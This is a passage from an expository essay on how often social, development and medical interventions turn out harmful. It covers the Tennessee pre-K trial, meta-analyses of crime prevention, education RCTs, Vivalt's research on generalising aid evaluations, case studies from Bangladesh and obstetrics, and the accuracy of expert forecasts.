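Unlike the first two programmes, Tennessee's pre-kindergarten is recent, large and similar to what many American states offer. It gives four-year-olds from low-income families a free year of preschool. Researchers at Vanderbilt University randomly assigned 2,990 children at oversubscribed sites to either an offer of a place or a waiting list.

Lipsey, Farran and Durkin (2018) reported the results up to third grade, when children are eight or nine. Among 1,076 children whose parents agreed to extra testing, those who attended the programme scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher at the end of the year, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But the other children caught up during kindergarten and then generally overtook them. In the third-grade state tests, children offered a place did worse than those on the waiting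 list. The difference in mathematics was roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Durkin, Lipsey, Farran and Wiesen (2022) followed the children to sixth grade, when they were about twelve. Those who had been offered preschool had lower test scores than those who had not in every year from third grade onwards, and the gap was largest in sixth grade. They also broke more school rules, attended less regularly and received special education more often.

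Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern in a trial of this size. The later test results come from state records for the full randomized sample, so they don't depend on which parents agreed to extra testing. Some children on the waiting list got a place anyway, and some who were offered a place didn't take it. This usually shrinks the difference between the groups, so attending probably had a larger effect than being offered a place.

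Much of the dispute is about what the trial compared. Some children on the waiting list went to Head Start, the federal preschool programme, or to private childcare, while others stayed at home. The result shows that Tennessee's programme was worse than this mixture, not that preschool is worse than no preschool. Critics also blame the quality of the classrooms. Tennessee met nearly all of a widely used set of national preschool standards, but these mostly cover things like class size and teachers' qualifications. Dale Farran, who helped lead the trial, has suggested that the children spent too much time listening to teachers and too little time playing. If she is right, another state could run a programme that helps.

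Others defend preschool by pointing to outcomes that appear later. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters studied Boston's preschools, which allocated places by lottery, and found no clear effect on test scores in school. Yet attending raised the share of children who went straight to college by about 8 percentage points, so school test scores can be a poor surrogate for success in adult life. But Boston's preschools also reduced serious discipline problems, whereas discipline got worse in Tennessee, so the Boston result offers limited reassurance about the Tennessee programme. The Tennessee trial is good evidence that one programme harmed children up to the age of twelve, but it doesn't show how they will fare as adults.

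### How often crime prevention does harm

These three cases became famous because their results were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often programmes do harm. McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, collected five types of crime prevention that had looked promising but did harm, but she did not count the programmes that had worked. Welsh and Rocque counted both, using 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social policy as Cochrane does for medicine. The reviews contained 574 studies and 645 separate effects on crime.

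An effect counted as harmful if the treated group did significantly worse than the control group on a measure of delinquency or offending. When a study had several follow-ups, only the latest counted. Programmes had to be aimed at individuals or families, which excluded measures such as street lighting, and studies had to measure crime before and after the programme in both groups.

| Type of programme | Effects | Significantly helpful | Not significant | Significantly harmful |
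|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Second visits after domestic violence calls | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Court-ordered programmes for domestic violence | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Sentences other than prison | 27 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Anti-bullying programmes | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 |
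| Seven other types | 251 | 83 | 168 | 0 |
| All | 645 | 232 (36%) | 391 (61%) | 22 (3%) |

The 22 harmful effects came from 22 different studies, or 3.8% of the 574 (95% confidence interval about 2.5% to 5.7%). Of the effects that were significant in either direction, 9% were harmful. Mentoring was one of the seven types with no harmful effects, although the most famous harmful programme in criminology was a form of mentoring. Seven of the 20 mentoring effects were significantly helpful.

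Some of the 22 harmful results are probably false alarms. If none of the programmes had any effect, chance would produce about 16 significant harmful results among 645. Many of the programmes did help, so the expected number is lower than 16, but not negligible. Welsh and Rocque warn that a single harmful result does not prove that a programme does harm. Ten of the 22 studies found benefits or no significant effect on other outcomes.

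Only three of the harmful results came from randomized trials: the two Scared Straight trials and one of an anti-bullying programme in Texas. The other 19 studies compared groups that were not randomly assigned. If judges sent the most difficult offenders to boot camp, for example, the camps would look harmful even if they were not. Drug courts can also pick the offenders most likely to succeed, which would make the courts look more effective than they are. In *When Helping Hurts*, Rubenson, Galbraith and colleagues (2021) similarly give flawed methods as one possible reason why programmes for gang members appear harmful.

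Measuring crime by police reports can also make a programme look harmful when it isn't. After some domestic violence calls, a police officer and a victims' advocate make a second visit to the home. In their 2008 Campbell review, Davis, Weisburd and Taylor found that these visits seemed to make victims slightly more willing to report further abuse. An increase in reports may therefore reflect more trust in the police rather than more violence.

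Other features of the count make harm look rarer than it is. Small studies often miss harm, as five of the seven Scared Straight trials did. Welsh and Rocque looked only at crime, so a programme that left crime unchanged but led to more alcoholism would count as a null result. They also left out the Cambridge-Somerville study, because none of the 15 reviews included it.

The 3.8% is therefore a rate of *detected* harm. It is lower than the 5% to 14% estimated earlier for established medical practices, but the two are hard to compare because the crime studies mix established programmes with new ones. The control groups also differ, since a medical practice is often tested against another treatment, which makes a worse result than the control group's more likely.

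### Rossi's iron law and large education trials

In 1987 the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law of evaluation", under which the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero. He meant it partly as a joke, but he had spent decades evaluating such programmes and seeing most of them fail.

An average of zero could mean that every programme does nothing, or that benefits and harms cancel out. The crime studies fit neither explanation, since significant benefits outnumber significant harms by more than ten to one. But many of those studies were not randomized, and Rossi predicted in another of his laws that better evaluations would give results closer to zero.

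In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a Washington non-profit, reviewed large education trials commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Of the 90 teaching methods, training courses and other interventions with results since 2002, 11 (12%) had positive effects and 79 had weak effects or none. The second category doesn't separate programmes that did nothing from programmes that did harm.

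*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 trials with more than 1.2 million students, commissioned by the US National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance and a British charity, the Education Endowment Foundation. The average gain in achievement was 0.06 standard deviations, slightly above the zero that Rossi's iron law predicts.

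The trials' confidence intervals were wide, at 0.30 standard deviations on average. An interval of that width, centred on the average effect, would include both a setback for students (a loss of 0.09) and a worthwhile improvement (a gain of 0.21). Lortie-Forgues and Inglis conclude that we often learn little from such trials about whether a programme works.

The same figures show how often an estimate would have the wrong sign. If a programme truly raises achievement by 0.06 and a trial has average precision, the trial's power is about 12%, almost the same as the median for the medical trials in Cochrane's database. About 22% of such trials would show a loss even though the programme helps, but fewer than 1% would show a statistically significant one. Negative estimates are therefore common in education research, and most are poor evidence of harm.

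The control group in these trials usually carries on with ordinary teaching, so a null result doesn't mean that a programme is useless. A new reading course may teach children to read even if it does no better than the old one.

Rossi suspected that the programmes chosen for evaluation are unusually weak, and his "zinc law" holds that only programmes likely to fail are evaluated. The audits of medical practices may have the same selection problem. However, the education funders often chose programmes that had shown promise in smaller studies, so their high rate of null results is harder to explain by a poor choice of programmes.

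### What unpublished results could change

Researchers may be reluctant to publish a finding that their programme hurt people. Of the 22 studies that found harm in Welsh and Rocque's count, 15 were unpublished reports or dissertations, which a search limited to journals and books would have missed. One of these was the 1967 Michigan trial of prison tours, which found that the visitors were more than twice as likely to reoffend. It was reported only in a brief internal document that gave the result little attention.

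Campbell reviewers look for unpublished work, so the 3.8% already includes these 15 studies, but it can't include studies that nobody reported or that the reviewers missed. If there were as many missing studies as known ones, and the missing ones showed significant harm twice as often, the overall rate would rise from 3.8% to about 5.7%. For it to reach 10%, about 16% of the missing studies would have to show significant harm, more than four times the known rate.

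Missing studies would probably add to the null results as well. Researchers have little reason to write up a programme that made no difference, and null results were already the most common among the studies reviewers found. The education collections are less prone to this problem because the funders commissioned the trials in advance and published reports whatever the result. They also contain far more weak and null results than successes, which suggests that clear benefits really are rare and that published research overstates how often social programmes work.

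## Evaluations of development aid

A programme that helps people in one place may harm them in another. Development economists have studied this closely because aid agencies often test a programme in one country and then copy it elsewhere. In the largest study, earlier results correctly predicted the direction of a programme's effect in a new setting about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Only about 5% of results in an early version of the same data showed statistically significant harm.

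### Why an effect can change sign

The economist Eva Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, gives a simple model of effect heterogeneity:

effect = β + γC

Here C is a feature of the place, β is the effect when C is zero, and γ is the change in the effect per unit of C. If β and γ have opposite signs, the programme helps in some places and does harm in others.

Suppose health workers persuade families to stop drinking from a polluted well. If there is clean water next door, each family's health improves by 0.3 on some scale. Every 100 metres they have to walk for it reduces the benefit by 0.1, because they drink less and store water for longer. The campaign therefore helps families who live 100 metres from clean water (+0.2), makes no difference at 300 metres and harms families at 500 metres (−0.2). Researchers who tested it only in villages with clean water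 nearby would correctly report a benefit, but a government that relied on their report could make people ill by repeating the campaign where clean water is farther away.

The same reasoning applies to medical care, including the fluid boluses in the FEAST trial. Differences in staff, management or participants can also change an effect, and researchers rarely measure all of them.

### The chance of the opposite sign

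If we know how much a programme's effects vary, we can estimate how often they will change sign. Suppose the true effects in different places follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t. When m is positive, the chance that a new place has a negative effect is

Φ(−m/t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the average benefit is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, then m/t is 0.5 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31. The programme would do harm in 31% of places, even though it helps on average and every study of it is accurate.

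The next table keeps the average benefit at 0.1 and changes only the spread. The last column leaves out harms smaller than 0.05.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Any harm | Harm greater than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% |

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the places made worse off lose about 0.13 on average, and the others gain about 0.20. A donor who cares only about the total would still fund the programme everywhere, but one who wants to avoid hurting anyone would first try to find out which places lose.

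A new study could also show the wrong sign through sampling error, which raises the chance of a negative estimate from 31% to 33% if the standard error is 0.1. The formula also assumes that the new place is exchangeable with the old ones and that effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve always gives harm some probability, so it is a poor assumption for a programme that can hardly hurt anyone.

### Vivalt's study

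*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) uses data from AidGrade, a non-profit research organisation that Vivalt founded. The data cover 20 types of intervention in developing countries, including cash payments to poor families, deworming, bed nets, school meals, small loans (microfinance) and lessons in managing money. AidGrade included published and unpublished studies, randomized or not, that tried to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Two people recorded each result independently, and a third settled any disagreements.

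The database contains 15,024 estimates from 635 papers, but few of them measured the same outcomes. The main unit of analysis is an *intervention-outcome pair*, such as the effect of school meals on attendance. In slides from June 2019, Vivalt (2019) reported 649 comparable results from 277 papers, counting only pairs that at least two papers had studied.

Vivalt first tried to predict each study's result from the others. In an interview with Giving What We Can, she uses the example of six papers on school meals and attendance. She pools the results of five, compares the pooled result with the sixth, and repeats this until each paper has been left out once. In the blog post *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us…*, she reports that when the predicted effect was higher by 1, the actual effect was higher by 0.6 to 0.7 on average, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor. But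 the predictions explained little of the variation between individual studies.

She then used a statistical model to separate real differences between studies from chance error. The model gives each pair an average effect and a spread of true effects, the m and t of the formula above. She used these to calculate how often a prediction about a similar programme elsewhere would have the right sign.

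*Generalisability*, Collins's chapter on the design of trials, reports that the prediction in the 2020 paper had the right sign 61% of the time for the median pair. Predictions of effect size were typically wrong by 249%, so if the average effect was 0.1, a typical error would be about 0.25. The 2019 slides gave somewhat better figures, 67% and 215%, so the results depend on details of the data and the model.

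The slides also divide 57 pairs into three equal groups by the size of their average effect and three by the spread of their true effects. The table shows how often the predicted sign was right:

| Average effect | Small spread | Medium spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| Medium | 77% | 62% | 53% |
| Large | 98% | 81% | 66% |

Predictions reached 90% accuracy for only a few pairs of programme and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, cash payments and school enrolment, and text message reminders and attendance. These cash programmes pay families only if their children go to school, which gives families a direct reason to enrol them. For most effects of microfinance and financial training, predictions were barely better than chance.

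### What the other 39% means

The 39% is the share of predictions that were wrong, not the share of aid programmes that do harm. If a programme has almost no effect anywhere, its effects will fall on both sides of zero, and nobody can predict the sign reliably. Such a programme wastes money but hardly hurts anyone. The simple formula gives 61% correct predictions when the spread of true effects is about 3.6 times the average effect, either because the spread is large or because the average is tiny.

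In the podcast episode *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Wiblin reports an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations and an average prediction error of 0.18. An error of that size would often be enough to turn an average benefit into a small harm.

In the 2019 slides, chance error accounts for only 9% of the variation in the evaluations' results. In the clinical trials in Cochrane's database, by contrast, chance was the main source of wrong signs. Differences between places explain only part of the other 91%, because two programmes called "microfinance" may offer different loans to different people, and some of the studies may be biased.

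The 39% is how often we would get the sign wrong by generalising from earlier evaluations, not how often experts get it wrong. AidGrade chose its 20 topics largely because enough studies of them existed, not because experts had confidently recommended them. Experts who know the local conditions might do better.

### How many evaluations find harm

An early draft of Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, as quoted in a forum post, reports that in the average intervention-outcome pair 37% of studies found a significant benefit, 58% found no significant effect and 5% found significant harm. So about 12% of the significant results were negative. The 5% and 12% rates are close to those for crime prevention (3.8% and 9%).

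The 5% and the 39% are compatible because most wrong predictions involve effects too small for an ordinary study to detect. As in the crime studies, some of the statistically significant harms are probably false positives. A programme can also worsen one outcome without being harmful overall. For example, a cash payment might reduce the hours parents work and still leave the family better off.

In the same draft, a study that found a significant benefit had a 32% chance of being followed by another that did. Vivalt told Giving What We Can that this calls for some caution, but that many studies are too small to detect a real effect. Most of the follow-up studies that did not find a significant benefit are therefore not reversals.

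Publication bias could make harm look rarer than it is. Vivalt writes in her blog post that she found surprisingly little evidence of this bias, especially among randomized trials. It has been a bigger problem in research on "nudges", small changes to letters or forms that encourage people to do something. In a study by DellaVigna and Linos that Collins describes, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American government teams. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. The average effect was still positive, so publication bias had exaggerated the benefit without changing its sign.

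*Site selection* is a separate problem. Researchers can only test a programme where a partner agrees, and those partners may run unusually good programmes or work in unusually promising places. Hunt Allcott found this pattern in 111 American trials in which households received reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Households at the first ten sites saved more energy than those at later sites, so predictions based on the first ten were too optimistic.

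In an earlier version of her paper, Vivalt (2016) found larger effects in smaller studies of aid programmes. She suggests that small programmes may have chosen their participants more carefully, that researchers may test small programmes only when they expect a large effect, or that small studies with large effects are more likely to be reported. If researchers choose promising programmes and capable partners, untested aid programmes probably do harm more often than tested ones. In medicine the opposite is probably true, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt.

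### Whether the evidence is still useful

Some readers concluded that there was little point in running such studies. On the podcast, Wiblin asked Vivalt why anyone would bother if the results don't apply elsewhere. In a forum post on whether her findings undermine evidence-based aid, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show…*, he wrote that he was inclined to rely less on published trials and more on general knowledge and everyday experience, though he recognised that everyday experience might generalise just as badly.

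Vivalt replied on the podcast that she was still an optimist. She said it was very hard to learn from evaluations, but she didn't want to claim that we learn nothing from them, and she asked what the alternative was. She would run more studies but choose them better, starting with programmes whose effects are uncertain and could turn out to be very good. In the comments on the forum post, she added that she welcomes any model that explains more of the variation.

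The earlier example shows why local evidence can be useful. Before any local trial, a programme with an average effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 31% chance of doing harm in a new place. After a trial there with a standard error of 0.1, the chance of harm falls to about 2% if the trial finds a benefit of 0.2, and rises to about 75% if it finds a loss of 0.1.

A trial may not need to be in the same country to be useful, and a local trial may not be much help to the country as a whole. Vivalt found that two results from the same country didn't predict each other very well. She is also sceptical of most explanations for why a programme worked in one place and failed in another, because people usually think of them after seeing the results.

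According to Wiblin, the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalising is much less of a problem than Vivalt does, and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it. Vivalt agrees with Glennerster and her co-author Mary Ann Bates that people pay too much attention to where a study took place. But she worries that small details of how staff run a programme may matter more than the mechanism by which it is supposed to work.

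Vivalt's attempts to explain the variation had mixed results. In her 2019 slides, she used the one study characteristic that best explained the variation for each of ten pairs of intervention and outcome. This reduced the unexplained variation (the variance of true effects) by two-thirds for deworming's effect on children's weight, but left it almost unchanged for most of the other pairs. Only nine studies measured the effect on weight, and Vivalt chose the characteristic after seeing which one fitted, so the improvement may not hold in new studies. She is more positive in the abstract of her 2020 paper, where she writes that study characteristics can appreciably reduce the variation.

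### Programmes run by governments

Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even when the studies had the same number of participants. The difference in the slides was 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, which could remove most of a typical benefit. If it lowered the average effect from 0.1 to 0.03 and the spread stayed at 0.2, the chance of harm in a new place would rise from 31% to 44%.

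This is a correlation, and government programmes may differ in other ways. Vivalt suggests that charities may manage their programmes better or spend more effort on each person. A large programme can also change the local economy. Small loans to a few shopkeepers might help them at the expense of their competitors, so a small study would find a benefit that disappears when everyone can borrow. Aid agencies often use a small trial by a charity to decide whether a government should run the programme nationally, so the pattern is worrying whatever its cause.

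### No Lean Season

A charity can have the same trouble when it expands. No Lean Season was a programme for poor farm workers in northern Bangladesh, who have little work between planting and harvest. It offered households a small loan or grant, about the price of a return bus ticket, if a member left to look for work. The charity Evidence Action ran it with a local partner, and GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, named it a top charity.

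The early evidence came from randomized trials, which GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* (2017) summarises:

| Trial | Households in the study | Sent a migrant without the offer | Sent a migrant with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,900 | 36% | 58% |
| 2014, few neighbours with offers | 5,792 in both 2014 groups and controls | 34% | 59% |
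| 2014, most neighbours with offers | as above | 34% | 74% |

In 2008, households that received an offer consumed 7% more than the others. Because the offer changed the behaviour of only about 22% of households, the average gain among those was about 32%. VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports a gain of 30% to 35%, and 550 to 700 extra calories per person per day. In 2014, the offer raised income by about 10%. A 2013 study did not increase migration, but the researchers thought political conditions in Bangladesh that year might explain this.

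In 2017, Evidence Action and the researchers tested the programme on a much larger scale, when it offered subsidies to more than 150,000 households (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019, *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*). This time the offer didn't increase migration, so it didn't raise income or consumption either.

GiveWell's account suggests that staff may have reached the wrong people. Many of the families that accept the first offer may be ones that would have migrated anyway, so a loan does not change whether they go. Staff were supposed to visit hesitant households up to three times, but they revisited only 20% of those that first said they were not interested. Of the households they did revisit, 60% accepted. Nearly two-thirds of the second offers came in November and December, when fewer people accepted.

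In a later paper, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) also blame the programme's management, arguing that staff with limited time concentrated on people who already planned to leave. Their preliminary draft estimates that the offer still increased migration at scale by 12 percentage points, less than the 25 to 40 points in the pilots.

Evidence Action closed No Lean Season in 2019. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons, the 2017 results and the end of the charity's contract with its local partner over bribery allegations, which an independent investigation could not confirm. The charity stressed that it was not saying the subsidies don't work. On the 2017 results alone, No Lean Season counts as a reversal to no benefit, but the failure was in a particular version of the programme rather than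 in the idea that migration helps poor families.

The programme may also have caused a harm that its main measures of success would not capture. In January 2019, a truck fell on a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five came from households in the programme, and four of those five were boys aged 15 to 17, although the rules required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action examined three trials and found no evidence that the programme had increased child migration.

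### Tubewells in Bangladesh

Experts have changed their minds twice about shallow tubewells, which are narrow pipes with a pump that brings up groundwater. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the Bangladeshi government, UNICEF, the World Bank and others paid for an estimated 8.6 million of them to protect families from the germs in ponds and rivers. At least 94% of rural Bangladeshis switched to groundwater. In the 1990s, researchers discovered that much of this groundwater contained arsenic, which causes cancer.

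According to *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019), the government and international donors began testing wells in 1999 and tested about 5 million. They painted 1.4 million contaminated wells red and 3.5 million safe ones green, and urged people to stop drinking from the red ones. About a fifth of the population switched to other sources. The paper calls the effort one of the most successful public health campaigns in recent history.

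But the new sources were often farther away or dirtier. Water from a backyard well is almost free of germs, and the family can drink it at once. Water from a distant well has to be stored, and dirty hands and cups contaminate it, while surface water is already contaminated when it is collected. Diarrhoea kills many young children in Bangladesh, so abandoning the backyard wells could lead to more deaths.

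Buchmann and colleagues compared 12,277 children from 2,862 households in Barisal, a heavily contaminated district. Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that one household's well can be contaminated while a neighbour's is clean, almost at random. Before the campaign, child death rates were nearly the same in both groups. After 2000, they were 46% higher in the households with contaminated wells, which the campaign had urged to switch to other water sources.

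The pattern across villages supports this explanation. Deep tubewells reach water that is usually free of arsenic. Child deaths rose sharply where there was no deep tubewell within 400 metres, but there was no measurable increase where families had several nearby. Whether the campaign helped or harmed a family's health could therefore depend on how far away the nearest clean well was.

This study was not a randomized trial, and other evidence conflicts with it. A column on the economics site Ideas for India reports that after the campaign, mothers in contaminated areas breastfed for longer and infant health improved. The two results are hard to reconcile. Breastfeeding protects babies from dirty water, so infants could have benefited while older children were harmed, but Buchmann and colleagues found more deaths among infants too.

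Whether the campaign did more harm than good depends on how dangerous the arsenic was. Buchmann and colleagues cite estimates that arsenic causes 0.3% of Bangladesh's total burden of disease, while diarrhoea causes 7% to 12%. They also cite an estimate that abandoning shallow wells raises a household's risk of diarrhoea by 20%. If the fifth of the population that switched water sources had an average risk of diarrhoea beforehand, the extra diarrhoea would add about 0.3% to 0.5% to the total burden. The campaign would then have done at least as much harm as good, even if it had prevented all the harm from arsenic.

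However, a study of more than 10,000 adults in another district attributed about 20% of deaths to arsenic. If the true share were anywhere near that, the campaign would have prevented many more deaths than it caused. Buchmann and colleagues argue that confounding inflated the estimate, because the villages with clean wells were richer. They found no measurable effect of arsenic on life expectancy in their own data, but diseases caused by arsenic can take decades to appear, and they surveyed people less than ten years after the campaign began. There is fairly strong evidence that some children died because their families stopped using the wells, but much weaker evidence on the campaign's total effect.

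### Steroids before premature birth

Doctors give steroids to women who are likely to give birth early, to help the baby's lungs mature. The first randomized trial, in New Zealand, was published in 1972. A 2006 Cochrane review of 21 trials found that steroids reduced newborn deaths by about 31%. Most of the evidence came from well-equipped hospitals, although most premature babies who die are born in poor countries. In 2012, a United Nations commission included the drugs on a list of 13 life-saving products that more women and children should receive.

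In the ACT trial, Althabe and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned about 100 areas in Argentina, Guatemala, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia to a training programme or to ordinary care. The programme taught health workers at every level, including those who attended home births, to identify women at risk of early labour, give them steroids and refer them to hospital. Because many women didn't know how far along they were, the investigators used very low birth weight as a stand-in for premature birth.

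The plan got steroids to more women. Among mothers of the smallest babies, 45% received them in the treatment areas, compared with 10% elsewhere. But the smallest babies died at about the same rate in the treatment areas (225 per 1,000) as elsewhere (232 per 1,000). Among all babies, the death rate within 28 days was 12% higher in the treatment areas (27.4 per 1,000 compared with 23.9; confidence interval 2% to 22%). Suspected infections among mothers were also more common there.

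Most of the women who received steroids didn't have one of these very small babies, so their babies had little to gain from the drug but were still exposed to any harm. Among the larger babies, about 16 per 1,000 died in the treatment areas and 14 per 1,000 in the others. This difference accounts for only about half of the extra deaths. The rest occurred because the treatment areas had more of the smallest babies, who are much more likely to die. Those areas could have had more of them because of chance, better records or an effect of the steroids on growth, so the headline figure overstates the trial's evidence that the drug killed babies.

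The World Health Organization then tested the drug itself under more controlled conditions. Its ACTION-I trial, published in 2020, randomized 2,852 women at 29 hospitals in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan to a steroid or a placebo. In the steroid group 19.6% of newborns died, compared with 23.5% in the placebo group (relative reduction 16%, confidence interval 3% to 28%). The mothers showed no sign of more infections. The trial stopped early because of the benefit. Stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect, but the result agrees with the older trials.

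| | ACT | ACTION-I |
|---|---|---|
| What the trial tested | A plan to expand steroid use | The drug against a placebo |
| Where women received it | Homes, clinics and hospitals | Hospitals that could care for premature babies |
| How staff dated the pregnancy | Mostly without ultrasound | Ultrasound |
| Women treated | Many who did not give birth early | Women at 26 to 33 weeks who were likely to give birth soon |
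| Newborn deaths | 12% higher among all babies | 16% lower among babies of women in the trial |

ACT and ACTION-I answered different questions, although an audit of medical practices might record the first as a reversal and the second as a reaffirmation. Steroids can save premature babies in a poor country, but a plan that also gives them to many women whose babies are not premature may do harm. In 2015, after ACT, the World Health Organization recommended the drugs only where staff can date the pregnancy accurately, birth is likely to be soon, the mother has no sign of infection, and both she and the baby can get adequate care. It kept these conditions when it updated its advice in 2022.

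## Expert predictions compared with results, including in AI

Researchers can also measure how often experts are wrong by asking them to predict an experiment's result before anyone knows it. Social scientists have collected tens of thousands of such forecasts. The average forecast is a useful guide to the result, but forecasters overestimate the effects, and more confident forecasters are less accurate. In a 2025 trial of AI programming tools, developers and outside experts all expected the tools to save time, but the tools slowed the work.

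### What a recorded forecast adds

Recorded forecasts come closer than the evidence so far to measuring how often experts misjudge an intervention. An auditor of medical practices has to infer what doctors believed from what they prescribed, but forecasters state their beliefs directly, usually as a number. They also can't revise a forecast afterwards, which prevents *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know a result to think they expected it all along. Forecasts also have a clear denominator, which is every forecast people submitted on a question.

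Forecasting a result differs from recommending a programme, because most forecasters answer a short survey about somebody else's experiment and lose little if they are wrong. Researchers also choose which experiments to collect forecasts for, and may prefer those with results that are hard to guess.

Comparing people's forecasts with research results is a fairly new practice. In *Predicting Social Science Results* (2025), Evans, Imai and Toussaert found 104 papers since 2015 that did this, covering more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. In earlier slides on the project, Evans and colleagues trace the idea to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s and report that 70 of the papers sought forecasts from academic experts. In 2019 Vivalt and two other economists, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, called for researchers to collect forecasts routinely. DellaVigna and Vivalt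 now run a website for collecting them, the Social Science Prediction Platform.

### Useful forecasts that are too optimistic

The largest analysis is *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which covers the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform. These projects received 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024, and results were available for 66 of them. The platform puts its number of forecasters at more than 4,700. Its surveys have covered many topics, including cash payments to poor families, teacher training in El Salvador and women's political participation.

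Forecasters overestimated the effects on average. But the average forecast for a treatment predicted its actual effect well, so forecasters could often tell which treatments would have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but experts in a study's field were no more accurate than other forecasters.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were no more accurate, and often less accurate, than those of simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect". The scientists overestimated how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate.

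The two results are compatible, because a forecaster can rank programmes correctly and still be badly wrong about all of them. Here is an invented example with effects in standard deviations:

| Programme | Forecast | Result | Error of the forecast | Error of guessing zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

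The forecaster puts the three programmes in the right order, but guessing zero would have been closer for each one. Dividing the forecasts by four reduces their average error to about 0.03, below the 0.05 from guessing zero. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this kind of correction, called shrinkage, and also recommend giving more weight to people whose forecasts have been accurate.

Evans and colleagues also found evidence of large forecasting errors. In their collection, results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero.

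Shrinking a forecast towards zero reduces its size but never changes its sign. If experts predict that a harmful programme will help, the corrected forecast will still be for a benefit, though a smaller one.

### How often forecasters get the sign wrong

These studies mostly measure errors in the size of an effect. The rate of sign errors is harder to interpret because it depends on how often interventions do harm. A forecaster who predicted that every programme would help would have the right sign for 91% of the statistically significant effects in Welsh and Rocque's count of crime prevention studies, and for about 88% in the early version of Vivalt's data on development aid. An expert who is right about the sign nine times in ten may therefore be unable to recognise a harmful programme.

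A fairer test is whether forecasts can identify the better of two policies, since always predicting a benefit doesn't help with that. Evans and colleagues tried six ways of combining forecasts to choose the better policy in each pair, such as averaging them or counting how many forecasters favoured each policy. Some of the six methods beat random guessing.

An experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2019), which Evans and colleagues use as an example, shows how a group of experts can get a sign wrong. The researchers handed in "lost" wallets to strangers in many countries and recorded how often the strangers tried to return them. Economists predicted the results:

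| Money in the wallet | Predicted return rate | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for the $94 wallets exactly, but they overestimated the rate for wallets with no money by 30 percentage points. As a result, they expected that adding $94 would lower the return rate by 3 points, when it actually raised it by 27. A policymaker who accurately predicts what will happen under a programme can likewise get the sign of its effect wrong by misjudging what would happen without it.

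Forecasters do better when they can see a published result. In several projects, researchers predicted whether a finding would *replicate*, meaning that a repeat of the study would find a significant effect in the same direction. Some answered surveys, while others traded contracts that paid $1 if the finding replicated. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* reports that these predictions were right 58% to 86% of the time, averaging 66% for surveys and 73% for markets. As with repeated clinical trials, few of the failures to replicate are likely to be sign errors.

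### Confidence and accuracy

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, a result that DellaVigna and Vivalt call perverse. Forecasters generally overestimate effects, and the more confident ones may be less accurate because they predict larger effects. The platform tells its users to treat high confidence as a warning sign.

Another project, the Forecasting Collaborative, asked teams of social scientists to forecast changes in society instead of the results of experiments. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, teams that had published on a topic were more accurate, but confidence did not make the same difference. This conflicts with the platform's finding that expertise in a field doesn't help. One possible reason is that someone who has studied a trend for years may know how it usually moves, but an expert on schools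 may know little about the effect of an untried kind of lesson.

These results are about a person's confidence in one forecast. They don't show that we should distrust doctors whose confidence is based on many large trials that agree. They are more relevant to experts who are confident without such evidence, and they give us no reason to prefer the most confident person in a debate.

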